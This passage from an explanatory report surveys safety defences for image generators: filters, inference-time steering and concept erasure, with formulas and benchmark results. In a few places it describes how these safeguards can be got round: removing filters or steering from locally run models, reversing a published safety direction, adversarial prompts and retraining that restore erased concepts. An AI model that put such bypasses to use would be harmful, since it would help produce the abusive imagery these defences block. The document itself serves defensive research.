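Prompt and output filters have the same trade-off between recall and precision as filters on training data. The in-generation detector blocked 7.4% of harmless captions at the threshold that caught 95% of adversarial prompts. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter with those error rates would stop 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a million, along with about 74,000 harmless ones, or 78 wrongly blocked requests for every harmful one caught. Few providers could run a business that way, so they have to let more harmful requests through. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would block around 4 million harmless pictures out of 4 billion in a week.

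Most of the burden of these filters falls on people who have done nothing wrong. A nurse who needs a diagram of a breast examination, or a novelist who wants a picture of a battlefield, often gets a refusal without a useful explanation. Filters may also affect some groups more than others. OpenAI once suspected that the classifiers it used to clean its training data were biased against pictures of women, and an output filter with the same bias would reject more harmless pictures of women than of men.

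Providers may also lose customers if their filters refuse too many requests. But a cautious company has reason to be strict, because an unsafe picture can cause a public scandal, while wrongly blocking a picture usually annoys only one person. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict OpenAI is, because its September system card gives no false-positive rate for ordinary requests.

Developers can make a filter's mistakes less disruptive. *SafeGuider*, another defence, produces a safe picture instead of a refusal or a black image. Someone whose harmless request the filter wrongly flags still gets a picture, though perhaps not the one they wanted.

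### Why filters are optional on open-weight models

In the Stable Diffusion release, CompVis keeps the Safety Checker in a separate folder, with its own 1.2-gigabyte weights file. The checker examines each picture after the generator has made it. The generator's weights don't depend on the checker, so a person who runs the model at home can leave it out and get the same pictures. Latent Guard, GuardT2I and the in-generation detector can also be left out, because they too are extra networks alongside the generator. Making a filter more accurate doesn't solve this problem, because the person it is meant to stop may be the one who decides whether to run it.

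Filters can still be effective when a website or app runs an open-weight model for its visitors. The filters run on the operator's server, where only the operator can remove them.

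## How can image generation be steered away from harmful content without retraining?

Inference-time steering changes the generation process while it runs, so that a risky prompt leads to a harmless picture instead of a refusal. The model's weights stay the same, so a provider can add steering to a finished model and can often change what it suppresses by editing a list of words.

### Negative prompts

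The simplest method is a negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain. Ordinary classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt. Ahn, Yoon and Baik (2026), in *EGLOCE*, write the version with a negative prompt as:

e = e(no prompt) + s [e(prompt) − e(unwanted)]

The new term, e(unwanted), is the denoiser's prediction when it receives the negative prompt, such as "nudity". Each step now pushes the whole picture towards the prompt and away from nudity, even if the picture is a landscape and no nudity is developing.

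### Safe Latent Diffusion

In 2023, Schramowski and colleagues published a more selective method in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They were worried about users getting harmful images by accident as well as about misuse. When they gave Stable Diffusion the same short, neutral prompt about people's bodies for each of 50 countries, 35% of the pictures contained nudity on average, but more than 75% did for Japan. A prompt filter would have had no obvious reason to block these prompts.

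Their method makes a third prediction at each step, e(unsafe), from a list of 20 terms such as "violence", "nudity" and "cruelty". It then subtracts a correction, g, inside the guidance formula:

e = e(no prompt) + s [e(prompt) − e(no prompt) − g]

g = m [e(unsafe) − e(no prompt)]

The program calculates m separately for every number in the latent grid:

- m = 0 if e(prompt) − e(unsafe) is at least λ
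- m = k × |e(prompt) − e(unsafe)|, up to a maximum of 1, otherwise

The threshold λ decides where the correction switches on, and k sets how quickly it reaches full strength. Schramowski and colleagues recommend a λ between 0 and 0.03 and a k between 100 and 3,000. The formula reduces to ordinary guidance where m is 0 and to the negative-prompt formula where m is 1. Safe Latent Diffusion is in effect a negative prompt that the program applies to only some of the numbers.

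Take a grid with only two numbers, and let s = 7, λ = 0.01 and k = 1,000. Suppose that the denoiser makes these predictions:

| Prediction | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| e(no prompt) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| e(prompt) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| e(unsafe) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For the first number, e(prompt) − e(unsafe) is −0.1, which is below λ, so the correction applies. Multiplying 0.1 by k gives 100, so m is capped at 1 and g is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The result is 0.2 + 7 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.5. For the second number, the same difference is 0.1, which is above λ, so g is 0 and the result is 0.1 + 7 × 0.2 = 1.5.

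Ordinary guidance would have given (0.9, 1.5), and a negative prompt would have given (−0.5, 0.8). Safe Latent Diffusion gives (−0.5, 1.5), which reverses the push on the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The rule is crude because the unsafe concept also raises the second number, from 0.1 to 0.2, but this goes uncorrected since the prompt raises that number further.

A warm-up setting limits side effects by leaving the first steps unsteered, so the overall composition stays the same. A momentum setting strengthens the correction by adding a running average of earlier corrections, so the method pushes harder on values it keeps moving in the same direction.

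Safe Latent Diffusion comes in four strengths, which other researchers have since compared on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the NudeNet detector to count exposed body parts in pictures generated from 931 I2P prompts. They also used harmless captions to measure the CLIP score, which shows how well pictures match their captions. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) used FID to measure how far the steered pictures for harmless captions differ from the unsteered ones. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means that they are more alike.

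| Strength | Exposed body parts removed | CLIP score, harmless captions | FID, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 24.56 | – |
| Weak | 12.1% | 24.57 | 11.09 |
| Medium | 44.7% | 24.17 | 12.26 |
| Strong | 71.1% | 23.57 | 14.56 |
| Max | 82.6% | 23.03 | 18.46 |

Each increase in strength removes more nudity and does more damage to harmless pictures. The method also slowed generation from 2.6 to about 9 seconds per picture when Kil and colleagues tested it on the same graphics card. The third prediction explains only part of the slowdown, so a better implementation might be faster.

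### SAFREE

SAFREE, which Jaehong Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the prompt's embeddings before the denoiser uses them. The defender first collects the embeddings of unsafe terms. All weighted sums of these embeddings form an unsafe subspace. SAFREE then looks for harmful tokens in the prompt and removes the part of each token's embedding that lies in the unsafe subspace, leaving only the part at right angles to it.

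Suppose, in two dimensions, that the unsafe subspace is the line along the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8), and that a token has the embedding x = (2, 1). The unsafe part of x is (x · u)u. Since x · u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, this part is (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the direction of u. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a token can lose its unsafe part and keep most of its other meaning. The method can also work on a word that is not on the list if its embedding points in a similar direction.

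In Kil and colleagues' tests, SAFREE changed harmless pictures less than Safe Latent Diffusion did, with an FID of 8.96, and took about as long. It performed poorly when suppressing several concepts at once. Kil and colleagues gave it 60 I2P prompts in each of seven categories, including violence, self-harm and hate. When it suppressed one category at a time, 54.5% of its pictures were acceptable and on topic. That share fell to 41.9% when it suppressed all seven together, mostly because more pictures were off topic.

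### Guidance from examples

Kil and colleagues' method, example-based spatial guidance, corrects only the affected part of the picture, steering it towards a safe alternative as well as away from harm. The defender divides a concept such as sexual content into narrower groups and pairs each with a replacement, such as "clothed body" for "naked body". Each group can also include a few example images.

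At each step, the program first checks whether the picture is heading towards the harmful concept. It calculates the cosine of the angle between two directions, e(prompt) − e(no prompt) and e(harmful) − e(no prompt). In the worked example above, these directions are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), so the cosine is 0.8. Steering against nudity starts when the cosine exceeds 0.6 and continues to the last step.

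The program next finds where in the picture the harmful content is forming. It uses the denoiser's cross-attention layers to see which regions respond to the harmful words or to the example images. This gives a mask, M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each region. The correction is then:

e = e(guided) + k M [e(safe) − e(harmful)]

Here e(guided) is the result of ordinary guidance, and k is again a strength setting. The example images only help to locate the content, so the method works without them, but less well. The timing check matters about as much as the example images. When Kil and colleagues steered at every step, the share of acceptable pictures across the seven I2P categories fell from 73.6% to 63.8%.

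The next table gives their results for nudity with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 1,000 adversarial prompts. A vision-language model classified which pictures fully broke the rules, and NudeNet was used as a second check. Safety-Guided Flow, another steering method, can run on top of SAFREE.

| Method | Full violations | Flagged by NudeNet | FID, harmless captions | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
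| No steering | 63.8% | 87.1% | – | 2.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (Max) | 46.1% | 82.2% | 18.46 | 8.9 |
| SAFREE | 20.2% | 32.4% | 8.96 | 8.7 |
| SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | 18.6% | 12.5% | 7.83 | 9.3 |
| Example-based guidance | 15.4% | 42.5% | 6.31 | 14.0 |

Example-based guidance scored best with the vision-language model, but NudeNet flagged more pictures from that method than from SAFREE. Kil and colleagues argue that NudeNet misclassifies swimwear as nudity and passes pictures that have degraded into noise. However, on a sample of pictures that people also rated, most raters agreed with only 38% of the vision-language model's verdicts of a full violation. The ranking of the best methods therefore depends on which judge is used, although Safe Latent Diffusion ranks last of the four with both.

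Example-based guidance held up better than SAFREE when suppressing all seven I2P categories at once. 73.1% of its pictures were acceptable, almost the same as when it suppressed one category at a time. This score counts off-topic pictures as failures, which makes sense for measuring usefulness to customers but less so for measuring harm prevention. On self-harm prompts, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion produced full violations in only 8.3% of pictures, compared with 28.3% for example-based guidance, but it scored far lower because 86.7% of its pictures were off topic.

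Kil and colleagues also tested their defence on two newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, it raised the share of acceptable pictures from 41.2% to 65.0%, compared with 47.9% for SAFREE. On FLUX.1-dev, it raised the share from 50.2% to 80.5%, but they tested no other defence on that model.

The method's main drawback is that it is slow, because it runs the denoiser about 11 times per step, compared with twice for ordinary guidance. Cutting the steps from 50 to 10 reduced the time to 2.8 seconds, and 60.2% of the pictures were still acceptable. The defender also has to tune the settings for each concept. Using the same settings for every concept lowered the 73.6% to 66.0%.

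### Adjusting the latent image

The methods so far alter the denoiser's predictions or the prompt's embeddings. EGLOCE, the method of Ahn and colleagues, adjusts the noisy latent image itself. Partway through generation, the program estimates what the finished picture will look like and uses CLIP to compare that estimate with two texts, the unwanted concept and the user's prompt. It then changes the latent image, z, to lower the first similarity and raise the second:

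z ← z − a ∇E(repel) − b ∇E(retain)

E(repel) is the picture's similarity to the unwanted concept, and E(retain) is minus its similarity to the prompt. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the quantity. The settings a and b are 10 and 5. The program repeats this update three times per step, but only in the middle of the process, because very early changes can spoil the picture and changes near the end have little effect.

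Ahn and colleagues added EGLOCE to four existing defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used NudeNet to count successful attacks. The gains were modest. On one large set of adversarial prompts, the success rate fell from 52.9% to 49.6% with SAFREE and from 91.2% to 89.2% with Safe Latent Diffusion. With ESD, a defence that edits the model's weights, it rose from 40.6% to 41.7%. Increasing the updates per step from three to seven lowered the rate with SAFREE to 44.5%, but more updates take longer and can leave visible flaws.

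Even the modest gain is uncertain, because the paper's supplement lists another run of SAFREE with EGLOCE at its default settings in which the success rate was 52.9%, the same as for SAFREE alone.

EGLOCE also raised CLIP scores on harmless captions, but this is weak evidence too, because the method works by increasing the similarity that CLIP measures. In one test, continuing the updates to the final step raised the score from 30.70 to 33.82, while the pictures looked almost the same. The similarity to nudity can likewise fall without any visible change. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest looking for a measure less prone to it. They don't report the extra time in seconds, but the program has to decode and score the unfinished picture about 50 times for each image.

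### Replacing internal activations

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) intervenes inside the denoiser. Besides attention layers, the denoiser contains feed-forward layers, which process each region of the picture separately. The numbers that pass through these layers are called activations. Sun and colleagues reasoned that only a small part of the activations represents any one concept.

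The defender runs the model on pairs of prompts, one with the unwanted concept and one without, and records its activations. A program then marks the activations that are important in both runs but more important when the concept is present. When the model is later used, the program replaces the marked activations with their averages from the runs without the concept and leaves the rest unchanged.

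On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ActErase cut the number of exposed body parts NudeNet detected from 665 to 6 across all 4,703 I2P prompts. Over seven sets of test prompts, most of them adversarial, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% for the two best rival methods, which both retrain the model. Sun and colleagues did not test Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE, so their results don't show whether ActErase is better than other steering methods.

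The defence slightly weakened the match between harmless pictures and their captions, lowering the CLIP score from 31.38 to 30.42. The pictures' FID, measured against real photographs, improved from 17.00 to 16.65. This balance depends on replacing few activations. A setting that replaced more raised the FID to 55, and replacing all of them raised it to 85. On the larger SDXL model, the rate of detected nudity fell from 7.04% to 0.43%, but the CLIP score dropped by almost two points.

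Preparation took about five minutes. Generating 1,000 pictures then took 800 seconds. The two retrained models, which need no steering while they run, took 700 and 800 seconds. Replacing activations therefore seems to add little time per picture, unlike the methods that need extra predictions.

### Repairing part of the picture

Disciplined Diffusion (Zhang and colleagues) combines a prompt check with an image repair. A small network compares the prompt's embedding with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt looks harmless, generation proceeds normally. Otherwise, the program makes a provisional picture that the user never sees and searches it for the harmful region.

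To find that region, the program divides the latent image into patches and adds noise to one patch at a time. It decodes each altered version and uses CLIP to measure how closely the resulting image matches the harmful concept. If adding noise to a patch makes the similarity fall sharply, that patch probably contains the harmful content. The program then alters only those patches.

Zhang and colleagues chose repair over refusal because an attacker can keep rewording a prompt and learn from the refusals which wordings the filter blocks and which it allows. If every request produces a picture, the attacker no longer gets this information. As with SafeGuider, a user whose prompt is wrongly flagged also still gets a picture.

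The argument is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on fixed collections of adversarial prompts, not against an attacker who adapts to the repaired pictures. Such an attacker can still use a nudity detector to score each picture and see whether a new wording has brought the forbidden content closer. A provider can also make refusals less useful to attackers by limiting repeated attempts or suspending accounts. Silent repair also has a drawback for honest users, who may not know why their picture looks odd or how to fix the request.

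On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Disciplined Diffusion removed 96.7% to 99.7% of exposed body parts across four sets of prompts, while the model's own Safety Checker removed 71% to 75%. The CLIP score on harmless captions fell only slightly, from 24.56 for the original model to 24.45.

Other figures in the same paper are less favourable. Between 14% and 24% of the pictures from adversarial prompts still failed the Safety Checker, though some of these may be false alarms. A second test of the full system on one of the four prompt sets gives a removal rate of 92.8%, compared with 99.5% in the main results. The method section says the repair blurs the marked region, but the discussion of sample pictures describes clothed figures and no blurring. Zhang and colleagues give no measured times, but they expect little delay for harmless prompts because the search for a harmful region runs only on flagged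 ones.

That selectivity matters to a large provider because steering that triples the time per picture would be very expensive to apply to billions of pictures a week, almost all of them harmless.

### Who can switch the steering off

None of these methods removes the suppressed concepts from the model. Kil and colleagues say their tests measure what the model produces while the steering is active, not whether the concept has been removed. If an attacker finds a prompt that doesn't trigger the steering, the unaltered model generates the image.

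On a hosted service, steering can add a useful layer between the prompt filter and the output filter. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can remove steering as easily as a filter, and images usually generate faster without it. Publishing a safety direction may also be risky, since someone can reverse it to steer images toward harmful content.

Website operators may also leave defences out. When Schramowski and colleagues tried a public image site built on Stable Diffusion, it returned, apparently without restriction, pictures that the Safety Checker would have withheld.

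## How is a harmful concept erased from the image-generating network?

Concept erasure edits a trained model's weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity. As with filtered training data, users can't simply switch this defence off, but further training can undo it.

Erasing a concept takes far less computation than retraining the model on filtered data. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, put the training time for Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data at 150,000 GPU hours. When they ran that model on the 4,703 I2P prompts, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), takes 1,000 small training updates.

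Most current work builds on ESD or on Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which some of the same researchers published five months later. ESD changes the weights gradually through training, while UCE calculates new ones in a single step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts the methods that edit weights into the same two families. Some of these methods retrain the text encoder, but ESD and UCE both edit the denoiser.

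### Training a model away from a concept

ESD needs the concept's name but no pictures of it. The developer makes two copies of the denoiser, freezes one and trains the other. The goal is a model that generates a picture x with probability

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

P₀(x) is the probability that the original model generates the image x, P₀(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. If two images were equally likely before erasure, but the first has a 0.9 probability of showing nudity and the second 0.01, erasure with η = 1 makes the second 90 times as likely as the first.

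Nobody can easily calculate such probabilities for whole pictures. But a denoiser only needs to know which small changes would make a picture more probable, which is the gradient of the log probability. Bayes' rule gives P₀(c | x) = P₀(x | c) P₀(c) / P₀(x). Substituting this into the goal and taking the gradient of the logarithm removes P₀(c), which doesn't depend on x, and leaves

∇log P₀(x) − η [∇log P₀(x | c) − ∇log P₀(x)]

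Apart from a scaling factor common to all the terms, each gradient here equals one of the denoiser's noise predictions. P₀(x) corresponds to the prediction without a prompt, and P₀(x | c) to the prediction with the concept as the prompt. The frozen copy, e₀, can therefore supply the target:

target = e₀(no prompt) − η [e₀(concept) − e₀(no prompt)]

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a guidance scale of −η. Training then minimises the squared difference between the trainable copy's prediction, e, and the target:

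loss = ‖e(concept) − target‖²

In each round, the trainable copy partly denoises a picture with the concept as its prompt. The frozen copy makes its two predictions from that partly denoised picture, and the program adjusts the trainable copy to bring its prediction closer to the target.

Suppose that, for one number in the latent grid, the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.3 for "nudity". With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1. If the trained model reaches that target and still predicts 0.2 without a prompt, ordinary guidance at a scale of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.5. The original model would have given 0.2 + 7 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.9. The sign changes because guidance now amplifies a push away from nudity instead of towards it.

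The best weights to train depend on the concept. Cross-attention layers respond to the words of the prompt, so training only those layers (a version called ESD-x) removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and has little effect on other painters. Nudity often appears without the prompt mentioning it, so for nudity Gandikota and colleagues train the other layers (ESD-u). ESD-u is more thorough but less selective. When they used it on Van Gogh, it also removed aspects of his style from pictures in other artists' styles.

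Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD removes sexual content about as well as Safe Latent Diffusion or training on censored data. Adversarial prompts and retraining can both recover erased concepts, contrary to the researchers' claim that users could not circumvent ESD even with access to the weights.

ESD's target specifies a direction to move away from, but not what to draw instead. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something completely unrelated and to disturb the layout of pictures unrelated to that concept.

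### Rewriting the attention matrices

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit only the matrices that turn the prompt's embeddings into keys and values for cross-attention. Let W₀ be one of these matrices, c the embedding of a concept to erase, r the embedding of its replacement, and p the embedding of a concept to keep. UCE looks for a new matrix, W, that minimises

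Σ ‖Wc − W₀r‖² + Σ ‖Wp − W₀p‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase and makes each one produce its replacement's output. The replacement is an empty prompt for nudity, and can be the word "art" for an artist's name. The second sum runs over the concepts to keep and keeps their outputs unchanged.

Both sums are quadratic in W, so setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

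W = (Σ W₀r cᵀ + Σ W₀p pᵀ)(Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

As an example, let the embeddings have two entries and let W₀ have a single row, (2, 1), so each output is one number. The concept to erase is "nudity", with c = (1, 2), and the concept to keep is "person", with p = (1, 0). The replacement is the empty prompt, with r = (0.5, 0). The original outputs are 4 for "nudity", 2 for "person" and 1 for the empty prompt.

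The first bracket is 1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 2). The second is a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 4), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the first bracket by this inverse gives W = (2, −0.5).

| Concept | Embedding | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nudity" (erase) | (1, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| "person" (keep) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Empty prompt | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
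| "swimwear" (on neither list) | (1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 |

After the edit, "nudity" gives the same output as the empty prompt, and the output for "person" is unchanged. But the output for "swimwear", whose embedding lies halfway between "nudity" and "person", has fallen by half. The same effect is useful when the unlisted word is a synonym such as "naked".

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the second bracket has no inverse when the lists contain only a few concepts. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that adding a third term to the objective makes the bracket invertible and helps preserve other concepts. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

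UCE's main comparison with ESD-u erased ten kinds of object one at a time and checked the pictures with an image classifier. The classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures after UCE and 12.6% after ESD-u, compared with 78.2% for the original model. It recognised the nine other objects 79.8% of the time after UCE and 63.2% after ESD-u. ESD-u did better on nudity, cutting the number of nude pictures from I2P prompts by 64%, compared with 49% for UCE. But ESD-u also changed harmless pictures about twice as much as UCE did, by a standard measure of visual difference.

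UCE worked well with 100 erased artists but not with 500. The CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 31.32 to 30.08 with 100 artists and to 21.06 with 500, and the FID rose from about 15 to 72. The edit met both conditions exactly in the small example, but this isn't generally possible with long lists. *SPEED* (2025) notes that the errors on preserved concepts have a lower bound above zero and accumulate with each concept erased.

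### Many concepts, or only some of the weights

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *MACE* to erase up to 100 concepts at once. They noticed that erasing a word can leave its meaning in the rest of the prompt, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, Stable Diffusion could still draw a puppy.

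MACE starts with a closed-form edit, similar to UCE's, that changes the keys and values of the words around the target. If the target is "airplane", the other words in the prompt get the keys and values they would have if "sky" replaced "airplane". MACE then trains a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA, for each concept. The original model generates eight pictures of the concept, a segmentation program outlines the concept in each one, and training reduces attention from the outlined regions to the concept's tokens. Finally, another closed-form calculation merges the LoRAs into one set of weights, which causes less interference than adding them together.

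Lu and colleagues also focus the training on later denoising steps. In the early steps, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker is a vague outline that could become a picture of anybody, so training on those steps could also damage pictures of other people, such as Paul Wesley.

*SalUn* (2023) limits the edit in another way, by changing only the weights that most influence the unwanted concept. It uses gradients to estimate each weight's influence. In principle, this should protect everything else the model can draw. In the nudity tests described below, SalUn resisted attacks much better than ESD and UCE but did far more damage to ordinary pictures.

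### Why erasure damages related concepts

A model uses many of the same weights to draw different concepts. The weights that help to draw Barack Obama also help to draw other men, so moving "Barack Obama" far from its original output can change pictures of Will Smith too. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports that erasing "nudity" lowers the quality of pictures of "woman" and "person".

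The usual remedy is to add a retention loss, which penalises changes to concepts that the developer wants to keep:

loss = ‖e(erased) − e₀(replacement)‖² + λ ‖e(kept) − e₀(kept)‖²

A larger λ gives retention more weight relative to erasure. UCE's second sum has the same purpose as the retention term. But a retention loss directly protects only the concepts the developer includes, and including everything else the model can draw would take far too much compute. Many methods instead protect a neutral prompt such as "a photo", which does little to preserve the concepts most similar to the erased one.

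The choice of replacement matters as well. If it is far from the original concept, the edit has to change the weights a great deal. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, limit that distance. Let g be the embedding of a broader concept that the developer chooses, such as "person" for Barack Obama. Their method has two main losses, applied to the key and value matrices:

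push = max(cos(Wc, W₀c) − m, 0)

pull = max(0.4 − cos(Wc, W₀g) / cos(W₀c, W₀g), 0)

The push loss moves the concept's output away from its original output until the cosine similarity between the two falls to m. The pull loss keeps the concept's similarity to the broader concept at 40% or more of its original value. If "nurse" starts with a similarity of 0.9 to "professional", the minimum is 0.36, and if "street performer" starts at 0.4, the minimum is 0.16.

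Two retention losses protect the outputs for the broader concept and the denoiser's prediction for an empty prompt. When Chatthee and colleagues left out these losses, pictures of other celebrities and artistic styles changed more for the same degree of erasure. They had not given the method any of those celebrities or styles during training, so the test measured protection of concepts the developer had not listed.

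Gentle editing can leave more of the erased concept for an attacker to find. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tension between minimising side effects and resisting adversarial prompts. Chatthee and colleagues' nudity tests show this tension. They measured damage with CMMD, which compares the edited model's pictures with the original model's (lower is better). Their method scored 1.43, but one type of attack still succeeded 83% of the time. The same attack succeeded only 8% of the time against STEREO, a method built to resist attacks, but STEREO's CMMD was 139.

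### Rotating the weights

UCE and similar methods add a correction to each attention matrix. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this changes more of the matrix than it needs to. Each column is a vector, and an added correction can change the columns' lengths and the angles between them as well as their directions.

To find out which of these properties matter, they altered the matrices in three ways and prompted the model for pictures of a cat. Halving every weight had almost no effect. Rotating all the columns together by a small amount changed what the pictures showed. Rotating each column separately badly damaged picture quality. They concluded that a concept's meaning depends mainly on the columns' direction, and that the model's general ability to generate images depends on the angles between columns.

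Orthogonal concept erasure (OCE) therefore multiplies the matrix by a rotation or reflection, P, which leaves all lengths and angles as they were. In its basic form, OCE minimises

Σ ‖PW₀c − W₀r‖² + Σ ‖PW₀p − W₀p‖², with PᵀP = I

This is UCE's objective with W replaced by PW₀. The condition PᵀP = I restricts P to rotations and reflections, and a standard matrix factorisation gives the best P without training. When there are many concepts to erase, matching each one to its own replacement creates conflicting requirements, so OCE treats them as one subspace and suppresses it, while still protecting each kept concept individually.

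In the main comparison, 100 celebrities were erased at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A face-recognition program then checked the generated pictures for those celebrities and for 100 others whom the edit should not have affected. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) here compares the edited model's pictures for ordinary captions with the unedited model's.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | FID | Editing time |
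|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.2% | 97.5% | – | – |
| ESD | 18.8% | 24.2% | 17.24 | 30 minutes |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% | 28.07 | 2.1 seconds |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% | 20.92 | 30 minutes |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% | 18.40 | 5.0 seconds |
| OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% | 18.33 | 4.3 seconds |

ESD has the best FID in the table, but it also erased most of the celebrities it should have kept. The time listed for SPEED excludes some preparation that OCE doesn't need.

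OCE's lead over SPEED is small, and its lead over UCE depends on the number of concepts erased. With ten celebrities, UCE left only 2.5% of the erased faces recognisable, and OCE left 0.6%. The rate of detected nudity on I2P prompts fell from 52% to 11% with OCE and to 24% with UCE. Adding adversarial training to OCE lowered that rate to 5% and cut the success rate of two sets of adversarial prompts to 1% or less.

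Rotation also has a drawback. Because OCE suppresses a whole subspace, the picture may show something between the erased concept and its replacement.

### Choosing a better target

Erasing "nudity" from a model may leave its response to related words largely unchanged. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the denoiser's predictions before and after ESD. ESD greatly changed the predictions for "nudity" and "naked", but changed those for "sexual" and "erotic" much less. The model treated with ESD still produced nudity for 20% of their test prompts without any attack, and for 76% after an attack optimised the prompts.

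AEGIS keeps the form of ESD's target but replaces the concept's name with an embedding, c′, that the program learns during training:

target = e₀(no prompt) − η [e₀(c′) − e₀(no prompt)]

The program adjusts c′ so that the frozen model's prediction for it stays close to both that model's prediction for "nudity" and the partly edited model's prediction for "nudity". Li and colleagues reason that this moves c′ towards the centre of a family of related meanings, so pushing away from c′ removes more of the family than pushing away from one word. Using this target in ESD cut the two failure rates from 20% to 6% and from 76% to 26%. The full method also trains on adversarial variants of the concept's name.

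AEGIS retains other abilities without a list of concepts to keep. Its retention loss is half the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones. At each update, the program compares the erasure gradient, g, with the retention gradient, h. If they conflict, meaning that g · h is negative, it uses

g − ω (g · h / ‖h‖²) h

ω varies between 0 and 1 during training. If g = (2, −1), h = (0, 1) and ω = 1, the corrected gradient is (2, 0). Training moves weights against the gradient, so using g alone would move the second weight further from its original value. The corrected gradient leaves the second weight unchanged, while training still erases the concept by changing the first.

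The next table gives the results of erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack column shows the lowest and highest success rates across three types of attack, and FID compares the model's ordinary pictures with real photographs.

| Method | Attack success rate | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83–100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| ESD | 70–88% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| UCE | 33–94% | 17.10 | 0.309 |
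| SalUn | 7–20% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| STEREO | 7–46% | 18.27 | 0.286 |
| AEGIS | 4–12% | 17.43 | 0.303 |

SalUn comes closest to AEGIS in resisting attacks, but its FID is double the unedited model's. AEGIS resists attacks better and damages image quality much less. It doesn't remove the concept completely, since up to one attack in eight still works.

### Training on the model's own path

Some erasure methods train only on half-finished pictures from the original model. Once the edited model starts to draw something different, its half-finished pictures differ from those used in training, and small errors can build up from one step to the next.

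Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, train the model on the path that it actually follows, which machine-learning researchers call on-policy training. The trainable copy generates a whole picture from noise for a prompt containing the unwanted concept. At every step, the program compares its next move with the one that a frozen copy would make from the same half-finished picture for a safe prompt:

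loss = Σ ½ ‖next(x, unwanted prompt) − next₀(x, safe prompt)‖²

Here x is the half-finished picture, and "next" is the picture one step later. When a prompt is unrelated to the concept, both copies receive it, so the formula becomes a retention loss.

ESD also trains on pictures that its trainable copy has partly denoised, so that part of OPSD-Erase is not new. OPSD-Erase differs in that it aims for a definite safe picture and checks every step on the way there. When Zheng and colleagues measured how far each step strayed from the safe one, OPSD-Erase strayed much less than UCE and two other methods. They left ESD out of that measurement, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from on-policy training and how much from the safe target.

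TRCE is another recent method that edits weights. It was tested on sexual content with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using I2P prompts and four sets of adversarial prompts.

| Method | Unsafe pictures, I2P | Unsafe pictures, adversarial sets | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.7% | 58–83% | 27.18 |
| ESD | 31.2% | 51–83% | 26.88 |
| UCE | 8.2% | 14–44% | 27.20 |
| MACE | 7.1% | 8–11% | 26.98 |
| TRCE | 1.3% | 0.7–2.0% | 26.89 |
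| OPSD-Erase | 0.5% | 0–2.0% | 27.23 |

These figures can't be compared directly with those for AEGIS. UCE let through 14% to 44% of the adversarial prompts in these tests and 33% to 94% of the attacks in Li and colleagues' tests. ESD's results vary even more. It removed 64% of nudity from I2P pictures in the UCE paper but only about a tenth of unsafe pictures here. Zheng and colleagues took some of the older methods' results from an earlier test protocol, which may explain part of the difference.

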